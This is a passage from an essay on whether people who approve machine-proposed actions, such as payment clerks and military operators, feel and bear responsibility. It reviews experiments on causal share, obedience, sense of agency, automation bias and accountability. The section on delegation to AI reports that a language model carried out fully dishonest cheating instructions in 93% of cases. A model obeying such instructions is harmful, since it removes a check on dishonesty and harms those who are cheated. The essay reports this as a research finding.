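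The students' ratings were lowest where their measured share was lowest. Across the six conditions, average ratings and average shares had a correlation of 0.94. This is good evidence that people can tell when they are contributing less. It does not show that they know how much they contribute, because Douer and Meyer had to convert ratings and shares to a common scale before comparing them. The data don't establish whether 2.5 out of 7 is the right rating for someone with a share of 46%.

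The model's predictions also rose and fell with the measured shares, but students with low ability and an accurate aid had a share of 46%, far above the predicted 12%. The second experiment found almost exactly the same result. These students gave too little weight to an aid that was much better than they were. Their input lowered sensitivity from the 2.3 that the aid had by itself to 2.0 for student and aid together, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the colour of the square.

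Douer and Meyer attribute this to students overestimating their own ability. The students noticed that the accurate aid was better than the other, and those with low ability rated themselves lower than the others did, but they did not adjust enough. They also rated their contribution low in this condition. An approver can therefore be right to feel less involved than usual and still interfere too much.

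Douer and Meyer analysed how the experimental conditions might have affected the students' ratings. The strongest link was through how good the students thought the aid was, while what they had actually contributed played a smaller part. Someone who judges this way will go wrong when the machine's reputation is wrong. For example, a clerk who has heard that the payment software is almost perfect may report contributing nothing, even in a week when the clerk corrected it repeatedly. However, the analysis cannot establish that the students' opinions of the aid shaped their ratings, because Douer and Meyer did not vary those opinions separately from the aid's quality.

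The students had advantages that most approvers lack. They knew their job was to compare the two aids' contributions, and they saw at once whether each decision was right. A payment clerk may hear about a mistake weeks later or never. The students also chose an action after seeing a recommendation, instead of confirming one the machine had prepared. Most were engineering undergraduates, who may be unusually good at judging a machine.

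The experiments also don't show whether the cadets who felt less responsible when given a recommendation were right to feel that way, because responsibility can include a duty that stays the same however good the advice is.

### What the number leaves out

A large share doesn't necessarily mean good work. If a clerk ignores the software and tosses a coin to decide each payment, the software's output doesn't help predict the clerk's decisions. The formula therefore gives a share of 1, the maximum influence, even though the clerk takes no care.

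The clerk with a share of 0.37 could be making an excellent correction or pressing the wrong button on every twentieth payment. The formula cannot distinguish between the two because it uses only the software's outputs and the clerk's decisions, not whether those decisions were right.

Suppose a clerk checks 1,000 payments against the suppliers' records. The software recommends releasing 800 and holding 200. Its only error is to recommend releasing the £18,400 payment to the fraudster, which the clerk stops. The clerk's share is about 0.015. A colleague who released all 800 without looking would have a share of 0. The colleague would lose the £18,400 that the clerk saved, yet their shares are almost the same, and the coin-tosser's is far higher than either.

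The share gives even stranger results when the software marks every payment "release", because knowing its output then cannot reduce uncertainty about the clerk's decision. A clerk who refuses one payment in 1,000 on a whim has a share of 1, because the uncertainty, only about 0.011 bits, is divided by itself. If the clerk never refuses, both entropies are zero and the share is undefined.

The choice of which decisions to count matters particularly for approvers, because many of them see only the actions that the machine proposes. The clerk's causal share could be 1 or undefined if it is calculated only from the invoices on the screen, but close to 0 if it includes those that the software held back without showing them. Anyone who reports a causal share for an approver needs to say which decisions it covers, and should give the two entropies as well as their ratio.

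The general form of the model can also understate a person's contribution, because it measures how uncertain the outcome remains once someone knows everything the machine measured and calculated, not only what it recommended. Suppose the software holds both the account number on the invoice and the one in the supplier's record but never compares them. The clerk compares them and rejects every payment where they differ. Anyone with the software's data could predict those rejections, so the clerk's share is zero, although only the clerk caught the fraud.

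The causal share can still show that approval changes nothing in a given job, but it measures statistical influence, not care or the power to prevent harm.

### The power to prevent harm

A cheese factory in Israel illustrates the difference between influence and power. Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019) studied it in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*. The factory has 30 milk containers, and when a sensor reports that one is empty, an operator presses a button to start an automatic wash. About once a month, a sensor short-circuits and reports this when the container still holds milk. If the operator then presses the button, detergent ruins the milk, at an average cost of 5,040 shekels.

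The operator can also check the container by leaving the control room for about 15 minutes, climbing a ladder and opening the lid. If it is empty, the delay costs 750 shekels.

The sensors are right in 99.975% of alerts. Operators estimated that they could tell from memory whether a container was empty about 90% of the time. If an operator thinks after an alert that the container still holds milk, there is still a 99.8% chance that it is empty. In that situation, pressing the button costs about 11 shekels on average, and going to look costs about 748. Douer and colleagues conclude that the operator should always press, which makes the operator's causal share zero.

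They then asked five people at the factory about a story in which an operator pressed the button and lost 2,000 litres of milk, worth 10,000 shekels. In the story, the shift supervisor had filled that container half an hour earlier but was out of the room. A control-room operator thought the operator in the story had acted more or less correctly and bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor, two managers and a production worker rated the operator's responsibility much higher. The supervisor held the operator fully responsible because the operator could have called him.

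Douer and colleagues regard these high ratings as a mistake similar to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character rather than their circumstances. They call the answers anecdotal, and only one of the five respondents was an operator, so the difference could reflect that person's views. The student experiments do not clearly support their explanation either. Students rated another person's responsibility higher than their own contribution, but they were asked whether a human "remains responsible" in the first case and how much they had relied on the aid in the second. When Douer and Meyer put the answers on a common scale, the two were similar.

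The supervisor may have been answering a different question, whether the operator could have prevented this loss. The operator's habit of pressing had no influence of its own on which containers the factory washed, but one phone call could have saved this milk. On the factory's own costs, going to look is worthwhile once the chance of a false alert exceeds about 13%. A full container lasts about four hours, so hearing that someone had filled this one half an hour ago would probably have raised the chance well above that.

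It is less obvious whether the operator should have used that power. Thirty containers produce about 144 alerts a day, or nearly 3,900 in a working month, and only one of them is false. If every call revealed whether the alert was false, calling before each wash would save about 1.3 shekels a call. When the supervisor said that the operator should have called, he knew which alert had been false, but the operator had to decide without knowing.

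Douer and Meyer discuss another measure, by Chockler and Halpern, that comes closer to power in one respect. It counts how many other things would have to change before a person's action made the difference to the outcome. If that number is N, the person's responsibility is 1/(N+1). The clerk's press already makes the difference, so N is 0 and the clerk's responsibility is 1, however reliable the software is. Douer and Meyer reject this measure for designing systems because it applies to one known set of actions and leaves out probability.

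It also overstates the power of some approvers. The weapon operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on would score 1 too, despite having no way to tell a wrong order from a right one. To prevent harm, an approver must be able to stop the action by refusing, have a way to tell when to refuse, and have enough time to do both.

### Judging a single decision

An average over many decisions cannot show what someone contributed to one of them. Douer and Meyer acknowledge this in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) and propose two further measures for single events.

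One measure estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the person. It compares the probabilities that the machine's information supports by itself, those that the person's own observations support, and those that an ideal reasoner would reach by combining the two. The closer the combined probabilities are to those based on the person's observations, the larger the person's share. The other measure rates how reasonable the action was, given what the person knew. The best available action scores 1, and actions with a lower expected value score less.

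In Douer and Meyer's example, a machine classifies an item as a signal, the kind of item people should accept. On the machine's evidence alone, the probability of a signal is 72%. On the person's own evidence alone, the person would put it at 1%. Combining the two gives 8%. The person rejects the item, and it turns out to have been a signal. Douer and Meyer calculate that the person supplied 79% of the information and that the rejection was fully reasonable, with a score of 1. The outcome was bad luck, which anyone making the same choice should expect 8% of the time.

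This calculation comes closer than the average share to what people want to know after something goes wrong. In the case of the lost £18,400, though, all the information on the clerk's screen came from the software, and nothing there suggested fraud. The clerk's share of the information is zero, so releasing the payment was reasonable. But the calculation takes what the clerk knew as given, so it leaves out why the clerk did not open the supplier's record.

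One could fix this by treating "check first" as a separate action, as the dairy study did. The score would then depend on what a check costs, how often it finds something, and the unit of money, because the formula uses exponentials. An action that is £2 worse than the best one scores about 0.14 if the calculation is in pounds and about 0.98 if it is in hundreds of pounds. The ranking of actions is more reliable than the scores because it doesn't change with the unit.

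### When a weak feeling is accurate

Clerks who say they make little difference are right if they almost always agree with the software and would rarely improve on its decisions. The students' ratings suggest that people can recognise this situation reasonably well, at least when they get quick feedback. But the same clerks may be wrong to think they could not have stopped a particular payment.

| Approver | Causal share | Power to prevent a wrong action |
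|---|---|---|
| Weapon operator who sees only a light and always presses | 0 | Almost none, because the operator cannot tell when to refuse |
| Dairy operator who always starts the wash | 0 | Real, but it takes thousands of calls to find one fault |
| Clerk who never opens the supplier's record, one click away | 0 | Real and cheap |
| Clerk who checks every payment and stops the false one | About 0.015 | Real, and the clerk uses it |
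| Clerk who tosses a coin | 1 | Real, but the clerk does not look |

The weapon operator is right to feel little influence over the outcome and unable to prevent it. The dairy operator is also right to feel little influence, but only partly right to feel unable to prevent a loss. The clerk who never opens the record has as little influence as either operator but much more power to prevent a loss. If opening the record takes 20 seconds, costs the company 10 pence of the clerk's time and always exposes a false number, it pays for itself whenever more than one payment in 184,000 would otherwise send £18,400 to a fraudster. Very few systems are reliable enough for the check to cost more than it saves.

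The share can also fall to zero because the clerk has stopped opening the records and so agrees with the software more often. The clerk's sense of making no difference is then accurate, but only because the clerk has stopped doing the part of the job that made a difference. To find out whether the job or the clerk is the cause of a low share, the company would need to have someone check the records and see what happens to the wrong payments.

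Felt agency can be too strong as well as too weak. *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency* reports that people felt more control over an automatically controlled object when it responded to their actions in ways irrelevant to the task. The paper suggests that such responses make the system seem less in control, so people wrongly credit themselves. If a button on the clerk's screen lit up and clicked convincingly, the clerk might feel more in control of each payment without having any more influence over which payments went out or being more likely to spot a false account number.

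## Whether weaker felt agency makes approvers less careful

A clerk may stop opening suppliers' records before approving payments because the payments no longer feel like their own doing. The clerk may also stop because the software has been right for months, because checking is dull, or because nobody asks about it. More wrong payments go out in every case, so finding that a careless approver also feels little agency does not show that the feeling caused the carelessness.

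### What a direct test would need

To test this, an experimenter would have to change felt agency, keep the rest of the job the same, and count how many wrong proposals people catch. Suppose two groups of clerks review the same payments with the same software, supplier records, deadline and stated error rate for the software. The green message always appears a quarter of a second after the press for one group, and after a longer, varying delay for the other. Short, predictable delays strengthened binding in the clock experiments, so the second group should feel less agency.

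The experimenter would then use both ratings and binding to check that felt agency differed between the groups, and would also check that both groups trusted the software equally and found the work equally demanding. Five in every hundred payments would have a false account number. A clerk who rejected every payment would stop all the false ones, so the experimenter would also have to count the good payments that clerks hold up.

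If one group of clerks catches 70% of the wrong payments and the other 60%, the test needs about 350 wrong payments per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each clerk reviews five of them, that means 70 clerks per group, or more if some clerks are much more careful than others.

None of the experiments on orders, shared tasks and delegation meets all these conditions. Most of the experiments that weaken felt agency give people no errors to catch, and those that include wrong advice do not change felt agency separately from the rest of the task.

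### From authorship to checking

The proposed mechanism has three steps. People who did not choose an action feel less like its author. This makes them pay less attention to its results, and they then put less effort into preventing bad ones.

The last step resembles social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a task when working in a group. For a payment clerk, the software would be the other member of the group. *Social Agency as a continuum* suggests that a weaker sense of agency may underlie both social loafing and the bystander effect, in which people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. But these effects can have other causes. For example, a person may loaf simply because they expect someone else to do the work.

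The mechanism also has a timing problem, because people attend to results only after pressing the button, when it is too late to check that payment. A clerk who watched the green message closely would still not learn from it that an account number was false. Attention to results could help with later payments if a clerk who takes a supplier's complaint seriously starts opening the records. The mechanism therefore depends on people learning from outcomes, which happens too slowly for most experiments on felt agency to detect.

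### Following orders

The best-known evidence for the first two steps comes from experiments on obedience. In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram found that most people would obey an experimenter who told them to give another person what appeared to be painful shocks. He said they underwent an agentic shift, handing authorship of the act to the person giving the orders. But as *Obedience induces agentic shifts* points out, people who claim they only followed orders may be trying to escape blame, so later researchers have measured binding as well.

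Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016), in *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, tested pairs of participants who took turns harming each other. One participant could raise her pay by pressing a key that took money from her partner or, in a second group, gave her partner a painful electric shock. In the free condition, she decided on each of 60 trials whether to do so, while the experimenter looked elsewhere. In the coerced condition, the experimenter stood beside her and told her which key to press. A tone followed each press, and she estimated the time between the two.

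Participants judged the gap to be 370 ms on average when they chose freely and 437 ms under orders. Their estimates under orders did not differ significantly from those in a control condition with no voluntary movement. Orders lengthened the estimates whether or not a particular press did any harm, so the effect came from the situation rather than the shock or the loss.

A second experiment repeated the result. Participants also rated how responsible they had felt in each condition, and scalp electrodes recorded an early brain response to the tone.

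| Condition | Felt responsibility | Size of the brain response to the tone |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice to harm | 87% | 10.7 microvolts |
| Order to harm or not to harm | 35% | 8.2 microvolts |
| Control, voluntary press | 56% | 11.1 microvolts |
| Control, passive movement | 18% | 10.0 microvolts |

Participants' brains responded less strongly to the tone when they acted under orders, although the tones were physically the same and equally predictable in all conditions. Caspar and colleagues conclude that coercion reduces how fully people process the results of their actions. Supporting the second step of the mechanism requires this kind of evidence.

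The control conditions complicate this link, though. Participants felt least responsible when their movement was passive, and their binding was then about as weak as it was under orders. If weak felt agency dampened the brain's response, the response should have been at least as small in the passive condition as under orders, but it was significantly larger (p = 0.003). Something else about the coerced condition probably contributed, perhaps the strain of having someone stand close by and order you to hurt another person, which a clerk confirming payments does not normally face.

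Following orders also seems to make a harm look less serious. In the experiment reported in *Obeying orders reduces vicarious brain activation towards victims' pain* (2020), participants rated shocks as less painful when they were ordered to give them than when they chose to, even though they knew the intensity was the same. When following orders, they also felt less responsible, and brain areas that respond to the sight of another person's pain were less active. The paper proposes that the weaker response to pain could be linked to the drop in felt responsibility and guilt, but doesn't claim that one causes the other.

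These findings are probably not limited to students. Neuroscience News' *Obeying Orders Lowers Moral Responsibility Perception in the Brain* describes a later brain-imaging experiment with civilians and officer cadets. It again found a weaker sense of agency, measured by binding, when people followed orders to give a mild shock.

None of these participants had anything to check. The experimenter told them which key to press, and pressing it was the whole task, so they had no opportunity to be careless. If the results did carry over to approvers, a clerk who only released what the software prepared would notice less of what followed, and a fraud would seem less bad.

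### An order and a proposal

Refusing an order is disobedience, and the participants under orders knew that the decision had already been made and that the experimenter would take it badly if they ignored it. A clerk who reviews proposals and has a working "Reject" button, by contrast, has a duty to refuse bad ones.

Brigaglia (2026), in *Obedience and voluntary control*, describes a middle position in which obedience is responsible only if the person who receives an order keeps some deliberate control over selecting their own action. A clerk whose "Reject" button is hard to use in practice has little of this control, so the experiments on orders are more relevant to that clerk.

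Being able to refuse also seems to affect felt agency. *Sense of agency in social hierarchies* (2023) reports experiments in which some participants acted as supervisors and others as subordinates. Felt agency differed greatly between the two roles, but it also differed greatly depending on whether people had a veto, how many options they had, and whether they made the decision or only carried it out. Results from people without a veto are therefore a poor guide to people who have one.

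In the same experiments, felt agency was closely related to felt responsibility but only weakly related to how people felt about the outcome. This casts some doubt on the mechanism, which depends on people who feel little agency caring less about what happens. A clerk might feel that the software paid the fraudster and still be horrified enough by the loss of £18,400 to check the next payment.

### Giving orders and passing them on

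An approver who releases a payment for software to carry out also resembles someone who gives an order. In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) tested whether the sense of agency that people lose when they obey passes to the person in command. They recruited 36 women in groups of three, who took turns as commander, agent and victim. In one condition, the agent freely decided whether to shock the victim for €0.05 while the commander watched. In the other, the commander decided, the agent pressed the key, and both earned €0.05 for each shock.

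| Role and condition | Felt responsibility | Average estimate of the gap between press and tone |
|---|---|---|
| Agent choosing freely | 89% | 437 ms |
| Agent under orders | 41% | 487 ms |
| Commander giving orders | 82% | 477 ms |
| Commander only watching | Not reported | 475 ms |

Agents showed less intentional binding when they obeyed orders. Commanders showed no more binding when they gave orders than when they only watched, since their estimates of the interval between action and outcome were just as long. Commanders still said they felt nearly as responsible as agents who chose for themselves.

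In this experiment, the same participants also chose to shock the victim in 31.6 of 60 trials as commanders and in 29.2 as free agents. The difference is small and only just significant (p = 0.044), but it is in the direction the mechanism predicts, since binding was weaker for commanders. It may have little to do with felt agency, though, because free agents sat face to face with the victim and pressed the key themselves, while commanders stood to one side and had someone else press it. The result also may not apply to careless approvers, who let harm happen rather than choosing it as the commanders did.

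In two later studies, Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022), in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, separated making a decision from relaying it. Commanders chose whether to order a shock. Intermediaries heard the experimenter's order and pressed a button to relay it, much as a clerk whose only button is "Release" relays the software's decision. A commander's order went to a person in some trials and to a simple mechanical robot in others.

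Choosing which order to give made surprisingly little difference. When the victim's hand twitched, activity in brain areas linked with empathy was about equally low in commanders and intermediaries, and lower than in people who had delivered shocks themselves. Binding did not differ between the two roles either. If approvers resemble these participants, giving them back the decision might not restore their attention to results as long as something else carries it out.

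The comparison with people who delivered shocks themselves relies on an earlier experiment with different participants. The brain-imaging study began with 40 people but kept only 23 for that analysis, mainly because 12 had given too few shocks to measure. The analysis therefore excluded the people most reluctant to do harm, who might have reacted most strongly to it.

A later brain response was stronger when the robot delivered the shock than when a person did, which goes against the idea that a machine in the chain dulls attention. People may find it harder to share responsibility with a machine they don't see as having intentions. They may find it easier with software that seems more like a colleague, but these studies did not test that.

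### Sharing a task

In experiments on orders, people lose the choice as well as the feeling of agency. Experiments on shared tasks come closer to changing felt agency alone. In *Beyond self-serving bias* (Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues, 2017), participants took voluntary actions with more or less negative outcomes, sometimes alone and sometimes with another person who could also have acted. Participants reported less agency over the results of their own actions when the other person was involved, even though it was always obvious who had caused each outcome.

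Feedback-related negativity, an electrical brain signal that follows news of how an action turned out, was also weaker when participants were not alone. The researchers use this signal as a sign of how closely people monitor outcomes. El Zein, Dolan and Bahrami (2022), in *Shared responsibility decreases the sense of agency in the human brain*, found something similar in a gambling task. Participants felt less responsible when they played as members of a team, and their brains responded less to the result about 200 ms after it appeared.

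People might say they had less control in order to shift blame for bad results. *Losing Control in Social Situations* tested this in a task where participants lost varying numbers of points, sometimes with another player present. If they were shifting blame, the other player's presence should have lowered their control ratings most after heavy losses. It lowered them by a similar amount however many points they lost. The paper proposes that the other player affects felt agency earlier, while people plan and carry out the action.

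That timing matters for approvers because they do their checking during planning. It also suggests another explanation, which is that extra mental work could weaken both agency and monitoring. A person who shares a task has to consider what the other player might do, which leaves less attention for the decision or its result. The direct test would have to keep workload constant to rule out this explanation.

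Participants in these experiments shared a task with other people. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* cites a study in which the presence of a robot also lowered felt agency, so machines may have the same effect. The brain signals show how people react to a result, and no participant in these experiments had to find a mistake before it took effect.

### Cheating through a machine

People behave differently when a machine acts for them. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* describes 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, published in *Nature* in 2025 by Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues. In the main task, participants saw a die roll and reported the result, earning more money for higher numbers. Some reported the number themselves, while others instructed an AI system, in one of three ways,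 to report it for them.

| How participants made their reports | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | 95% |
| By telling the machine which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| By choosing an honest, partly honest or dishonest player's data to train it | About half |
| By setting a seven-point scale between accuracy and profit | 12–16% |

The less precisely people had to say what they wanted, the more they cheated. Rahwan explains this by a "convenient moral distance" between people and their actions, which sounds much like weak felt agency. But the institute's account reports only the rates of cheating, not ratings of felt responsibility or agency, so it cannot show that people cheated because they felt less agency. A simpler explanation is that participants who move the scale a little towards profit need not admit, even to themselves, that they asked for a lie.

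The participants were also giving commands, and they gained by cheating. A clerk who approves a false payment usually gains only time. The studies are more relevant to approvers who profit from doubtful actions, such as a salesperson who confirms an exaggerated claim that software has drafted. The salesperson may already know the claim is false, in which case paying more attention would not help.

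Replacing a human agent with a machine can also remove a check on dishonesty, and the approver may then be the only person left who might object. When people wrote fully dishonest instructions for the die-roll task, human agents carried them out 42% of the time and a language model did so 93% of the time.

### Wrong advice under time pressure

Experiments with military personnel come closer to an approver's work, because participants receive a specific recommendation and can refuse it. In the experiment with 4-second and 15-second limits, cadets and officers felt less responsible when they had AI advice, but their decisions did not clearly change. Salatino and colleagues report an effect on attack rates only for the type of scenario. Participants attacked in 96% of trials where an attack was clearly justified, 2% where it was clearly wrong and 60% where it was morally difficult. In the earlier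 pilot, cadets' response times also did not fall overall with machine support.

*Split-Second Decisions* describes a similar experiment in which cadets and officers decided whether to bomb a position, with or without AI support and under high or low time pressure. Some of the AI's suggestions were obviously wrong. Participants were more likely to make these wrong choices when the AI suggested them, and they also felt less responsible when they worked with it.

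Participants' sense of responsibility fell most under high time pressure, but they did not follow wrong advice more often when they had less time. If feeling less responsible made people careless, they should have made the most mistakes under high time pressure. This result counts against the claim that weaker felt agency makes approvers less careful, but it does not refute it, because the experiment might have missed a small increase in mistakes and felt responsibility is not the same as felt agency.

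Participants also adjusted how responsible they felt when the AI made a mistake. Catching errors may therefore affect how responsible people feel, as well as being affected by it. Someone who overrules a bad suggestion has contributed more to the decision and so has good reason to feel more responsible for it. A researcher who found that careful approvers feel more agency would need to know whether the care or the feeling came first.

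Mistakes are also harder to count in the morally difficult scenarios. To choose these, the researchers had five officers rate 128 situations and then asked five others whether they would attack in the hardest 55. In the 15 scenarios the researchers kept, the second group chose to attack only 20% of the time, so its members did not all agree. A participant who accepts the AI's advice in such a case may have thought hard about it, so this is much weaker evidence of carelessness than accepting an obviously wrong suggestion.

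Time pressure can make people miss errors even when their sense of agency is not reduced. Salatino and colleagues describe an experiment by Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in which participants assigned unmanned vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting automated advice. Participants detected fewer of the automation's errors when they had 12 seconds to decide than when they had 25. In a luggage-screening experiment by Rieger and Manzey (2022), participants had either 9 or 4.5 seconds to inspect each X-ray image, and the shorter time hurt their performance whether or not they had an automated aid. A clerk with 300 payments to approve could miss errors for the same reason while feeling full agency over each approval.

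### Trust, complacency and attention

Engineers explained missed errors long before anyone connected them with felt agency. They distinguish errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, from errors of commission, in which a person follows a machine's cue even though other evidence shows it is wrong. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes NASA experiments in which flight crews using electronic checklists followed automated cues even when the cues were wrong.

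One explanation is trust. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed that it can extend even to decisions about killing. In the first of two experiments, 135 participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to recall which symbol it had carried. After a humanlike robot gave its opinion, they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

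The robot told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. It actually agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants changed their identification in 58% of cases, and their accuracy dropped from 72% to 54%.

Participants did not follow the robot blindly, since they gave way more often when their first answer had been wrong. If their changes of mind had been unrelated to whether their first answer was right, accuracy would have dropped to about 46%. Those who changed their minds had also been less confident to begin with (49%, against 66% for those who stood firm). Participants who considered the robot more intelligent were more likely to reverse their decisions, which Holbrook and colleagues take as a sign that people deferred to its apparent competence rather than to its authority.

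A loss of felt agency isn't needed to explain this pattern. An uncertain person has a reason to listen to an adviser that seems capable, and these participants never learned how often the robot was right. They trusted it too much, and a stronger sense of agency might not have corrected that. An approver who feels in control but thinks the software is nearly perfect will still approve its mistakes.

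Human advisers have this influence too. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work with either a robot or a human adviser for three months and then decide how to trade soldiers' lives against civilians'. After the adviser recommended the option with the fewest deaths overall, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human changed their answers. When the adviser then recommended the opposite, 28 of those 30 changed again. Revising a hard judgement twice may show open-mindedness or a lack of conviction.

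Complacency is a different explanation. It develops as people get used to an aid that is usually right and stop looking for the cases where it is wrong. A decline in checking over time supports this explanation better than an average level of checking does. According to Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026), researchers at Wharton found in January 2026 that people who use chatbots spend less and less time scrutinising the answers. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender", which the article says includes relying on answers that people know to be wrong.

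Neither trust nor inattention can explain that last part. It might occur because people no longer regard the answer as theirs, or equally because they see the mistake and cannot be bothered to fix it. Only measuring both felt agency and the time spent checking could distinguish these explanations.

Teaching can change some of these habits. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) reports research suggesting that cadets at the US Military Academy can learn to be more appropriately sceptical of AI. If teaching people what machines get wrong is enough to make them more careful, they were careless at least partly because they misjudged the machine.

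The rival explanations predict different things, and this makes them easier to test than to argue about.

| Why approvers miss wrong proposals | What should make them catch more |
|---|---|
| Weak felt agency | Restoring the feeling while the rest of the job stays the same |
| Too much trust | Accurate information about how often the software errs |
| Complacency | Regular experience of the software being wrong |
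| Lapses of attention | Shorter sessions and fewer competing tasks |
| A sensible decision not to check | Cheaper checks, or costlier mistakes |

The last row fits the dairy operators, for whom going to look would have taken more effort than it saved. An experimenter who counts missed errors therefore also has to consider whether finding them would have been worth the effort.

### Holding approvers to account

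People who expect to answer for their decisions make fewer of these errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, found that participants used an automated aid more critically when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. The researchers attributed errors of omission to falling vigilance, and errors of commission to overlooked information and a belief that the aid had better judgement.

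The experiment is more than 25 years old, and its automated aids were much simpler than today's AI systems. It is still relevant to the mechanism because participants took more care even though the machine did the same share of the work. Giving approvers a reason to check may therefore be enough to make them more careful, even if they feel little agency.

But accountability might work through felt agency. A clerk who knows that an auditor will ask about a payment may start to regard it as their own and check it for that reason. Or the clerk may still feel like a bystander and check only to avoid trouble. An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by comparing four groups of clerks, with strong or weak felt agency and with or without an expected audit. If clerks who expect an audit catch as many wrong payments when their felt agency is weak as when it is strong, a company could get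 careful approvers without changing how confirming feels.

### Why approval rates are not enough

Many people now approve requests from AI agents, programs that carry out a task in steps and may ask permission before they edit a file, run a command or send a message. The companies that make these agents can easily count how often users approve requests, but a high approval rate is weak evidence that users are careless unless one knows how many of the requests should have been refused.

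Suppose software proposes 10,000 payments and 100 of them are wrong. One clerk checks every payment and rejects exactly the 100 wrong ones. A second clerk rejects 100 at random, without checking any, to seem diligent, and on average stops one wrong payment. Both have an approval rate of 99%. A third clerk who approves everything has a rate of 100%, only one point higher.

The rate also depends on which requests reach the user. People who let an agent take harmless steps without asking see only the riskier requests, and may reject a larger share of them than a less careful user who has never changed the settings rejects overall. Others approve a step to see what it does, then decide whether to keep the result or undo it.

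Felt agency is even harder to infer from the figure. Someone who asks an agent to repair a program and approves forty steps may feel the repair is entirely their own work, because every step serves an aim they chose. The agent may feel out of control to someone who keeps rejecting its requests.

A company could test how careful its approvers are by slipping in some wrong but harmless requests and counting how many they reject, along with how many good requests they reject by mistake. It would have to measure their sense of agency separately.

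## Whether weaker felt agency reduces blame

Most people accept that someone deserves less blame for harm they had little power to prevent. Bonicalzi and Haggard (2019), in *Responsibility Between Neuroscience and Criminal Law*, call it intuitive that criminal liability is unjust when the defendant lacked significant control over what happened. Approvers often have less control than people who choose an action themselves, and they may also feel less in control. The lack of control is what excuses them, but it is easy to mistake the weak feeling for the excuse because the two tend to occur together.

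### One transfer, four clerks

Suppose a fraudster changes the account number in a café owner's payment instruction, and her bank's software prepares a transfer of £60,000 to the wrong account. The bank requires clerks to compare the account number with the one in the customer's file before they confirm a transfer. The correct number is in her file, but a clerk confirms the transfer without opening it. The owner can't pay her staff, and the café closes within a month.

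Four hypothetical clerks each confirm this transfer under different conditions. Asha and Ben can open a file in 20 seconds and have time to check every transfer. Carla and Dev each handle 300 transfers a day, but their files take six minutes to open and they have three hours a day for checking, so they can check only 30. All four can reject a transfer. When they press "Confirm", Asha and Carla feel that they are sending the money themselves, while Ben and Dev have little sense of doing so.

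| Clerk | Control over the transfer | Feeling of sending the money | What the clerk deserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | High | Strong | Blame for skipping an easy check |
| Ben | High | Weak | The same as Asha, unless the weak feeling counts in his favour |
| Carla | Low | Strong | Little or no blame, if she used her checking time sensibly |
| Dev | Low | Weak | Little or no blame, on the same condition |

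All four could have assessed this transfer, but Carla could have done so only by leaving another one unchecked. If she spent her three hours on the transfers that looked most suspicious, and this one looked ordinary, she did about as much as the bank could reasonably expect. She may still feel terribly guilty because the transfer felt so much like her own act, but that doesn't show that she deserves blame. Dev deserves the same as Carla if he used his time equally well. If he spent the three hours on his phone, he deserves more blame than she does, even though the transfer felt less like his own act.

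People can also feel in control of things they don't control. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* cites a survey of pedestrian crossings in New York, which found that most buttons did nothing because timers changed the lights. A pedestrian who presses one may feel that they stopped the traffic, but nobody would blame them for making a driver late.

Ben's case is hard because he had the same file, the same 20 seconds and the same power to refuse as Asha. Anyone who thinks he deserves less blame has to explain why a weaker sense of agency makes a difference.

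### Seeing oneself as the source

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza offer one possible explanation in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They argue that people are morally responsible for actions that come from a process, such as ordinary deliberation, that responds to reasons and is their own. People make the process their own by taking responsibility for it. To do this, they must see themselves as the source of their behaviour, meaning that their choices have effects in the world. They must also accept that others may fairly praise or resent them for how they use that power, and base this view of themselves on the evidence.

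Someone defending Ben could say that he doesn't see himself as the source of the transfers. He has never sent one without the software, and pressing "Confirm" has never felt like sending money, so he may have come to think of the transfers as the software's work.

But Fischer and Ravizza describe a view of oneself that people form as they grow up and that covers whole kinds of action. Ben doesn't lose that view whenever he feels less agency over a particular action. He knows that his choices have effects when he drives a car or sends an email, and that the money stays where it is until he presses the button.

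A person can know they caused an outcome without feeling that they did. In Didion and colleagues' ghost game, players who chose a direction said they had caused the character's movement, but their time estimates showed no temporal binding for it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science classifies failing to feel responsible for the outcome of one's own action as an error in the sense of agency.

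Ben might have gone further and persuaded himself that the software really sends the money. Taken literally, the requirement would then excuse him, along with anyone else who talked themselves out of believing that their choices had effects. Excusing him seems too generous when his screen shows the transfer waiting for his approval.

Bonicalzi and Haggard make a related argument about the law. They think only people who can perceive themselves as the cause of their actions can learn which actions to repeat and which to avoid, so it might be unfair to punish someone who lacks this experience. The argument is persuasive for a person who never has the experience. But Ben has it in the rest of his life, and once he hears that the café has closed, he can connect the closure with what he did.

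### Whether the missing feeling makes checking harder

David Brink and Dana Nelkin's view suggests a different way the feeling could affect blame. In *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility* (2013), they argue that people deserve blame for wrongdoing only if they had a fair opportunity to avoid it, which means they could recognise and act on the relevant reasons and their situation left them free to do so. In *Difficulty and Degrees of Moral Praiseworthiness and Blameworthiness* (2016), Nelkin adds that opportunity comes in degrees. The more effort or sacrifice it takes to do the right thing, the less blame a person deserves for failing to do it.

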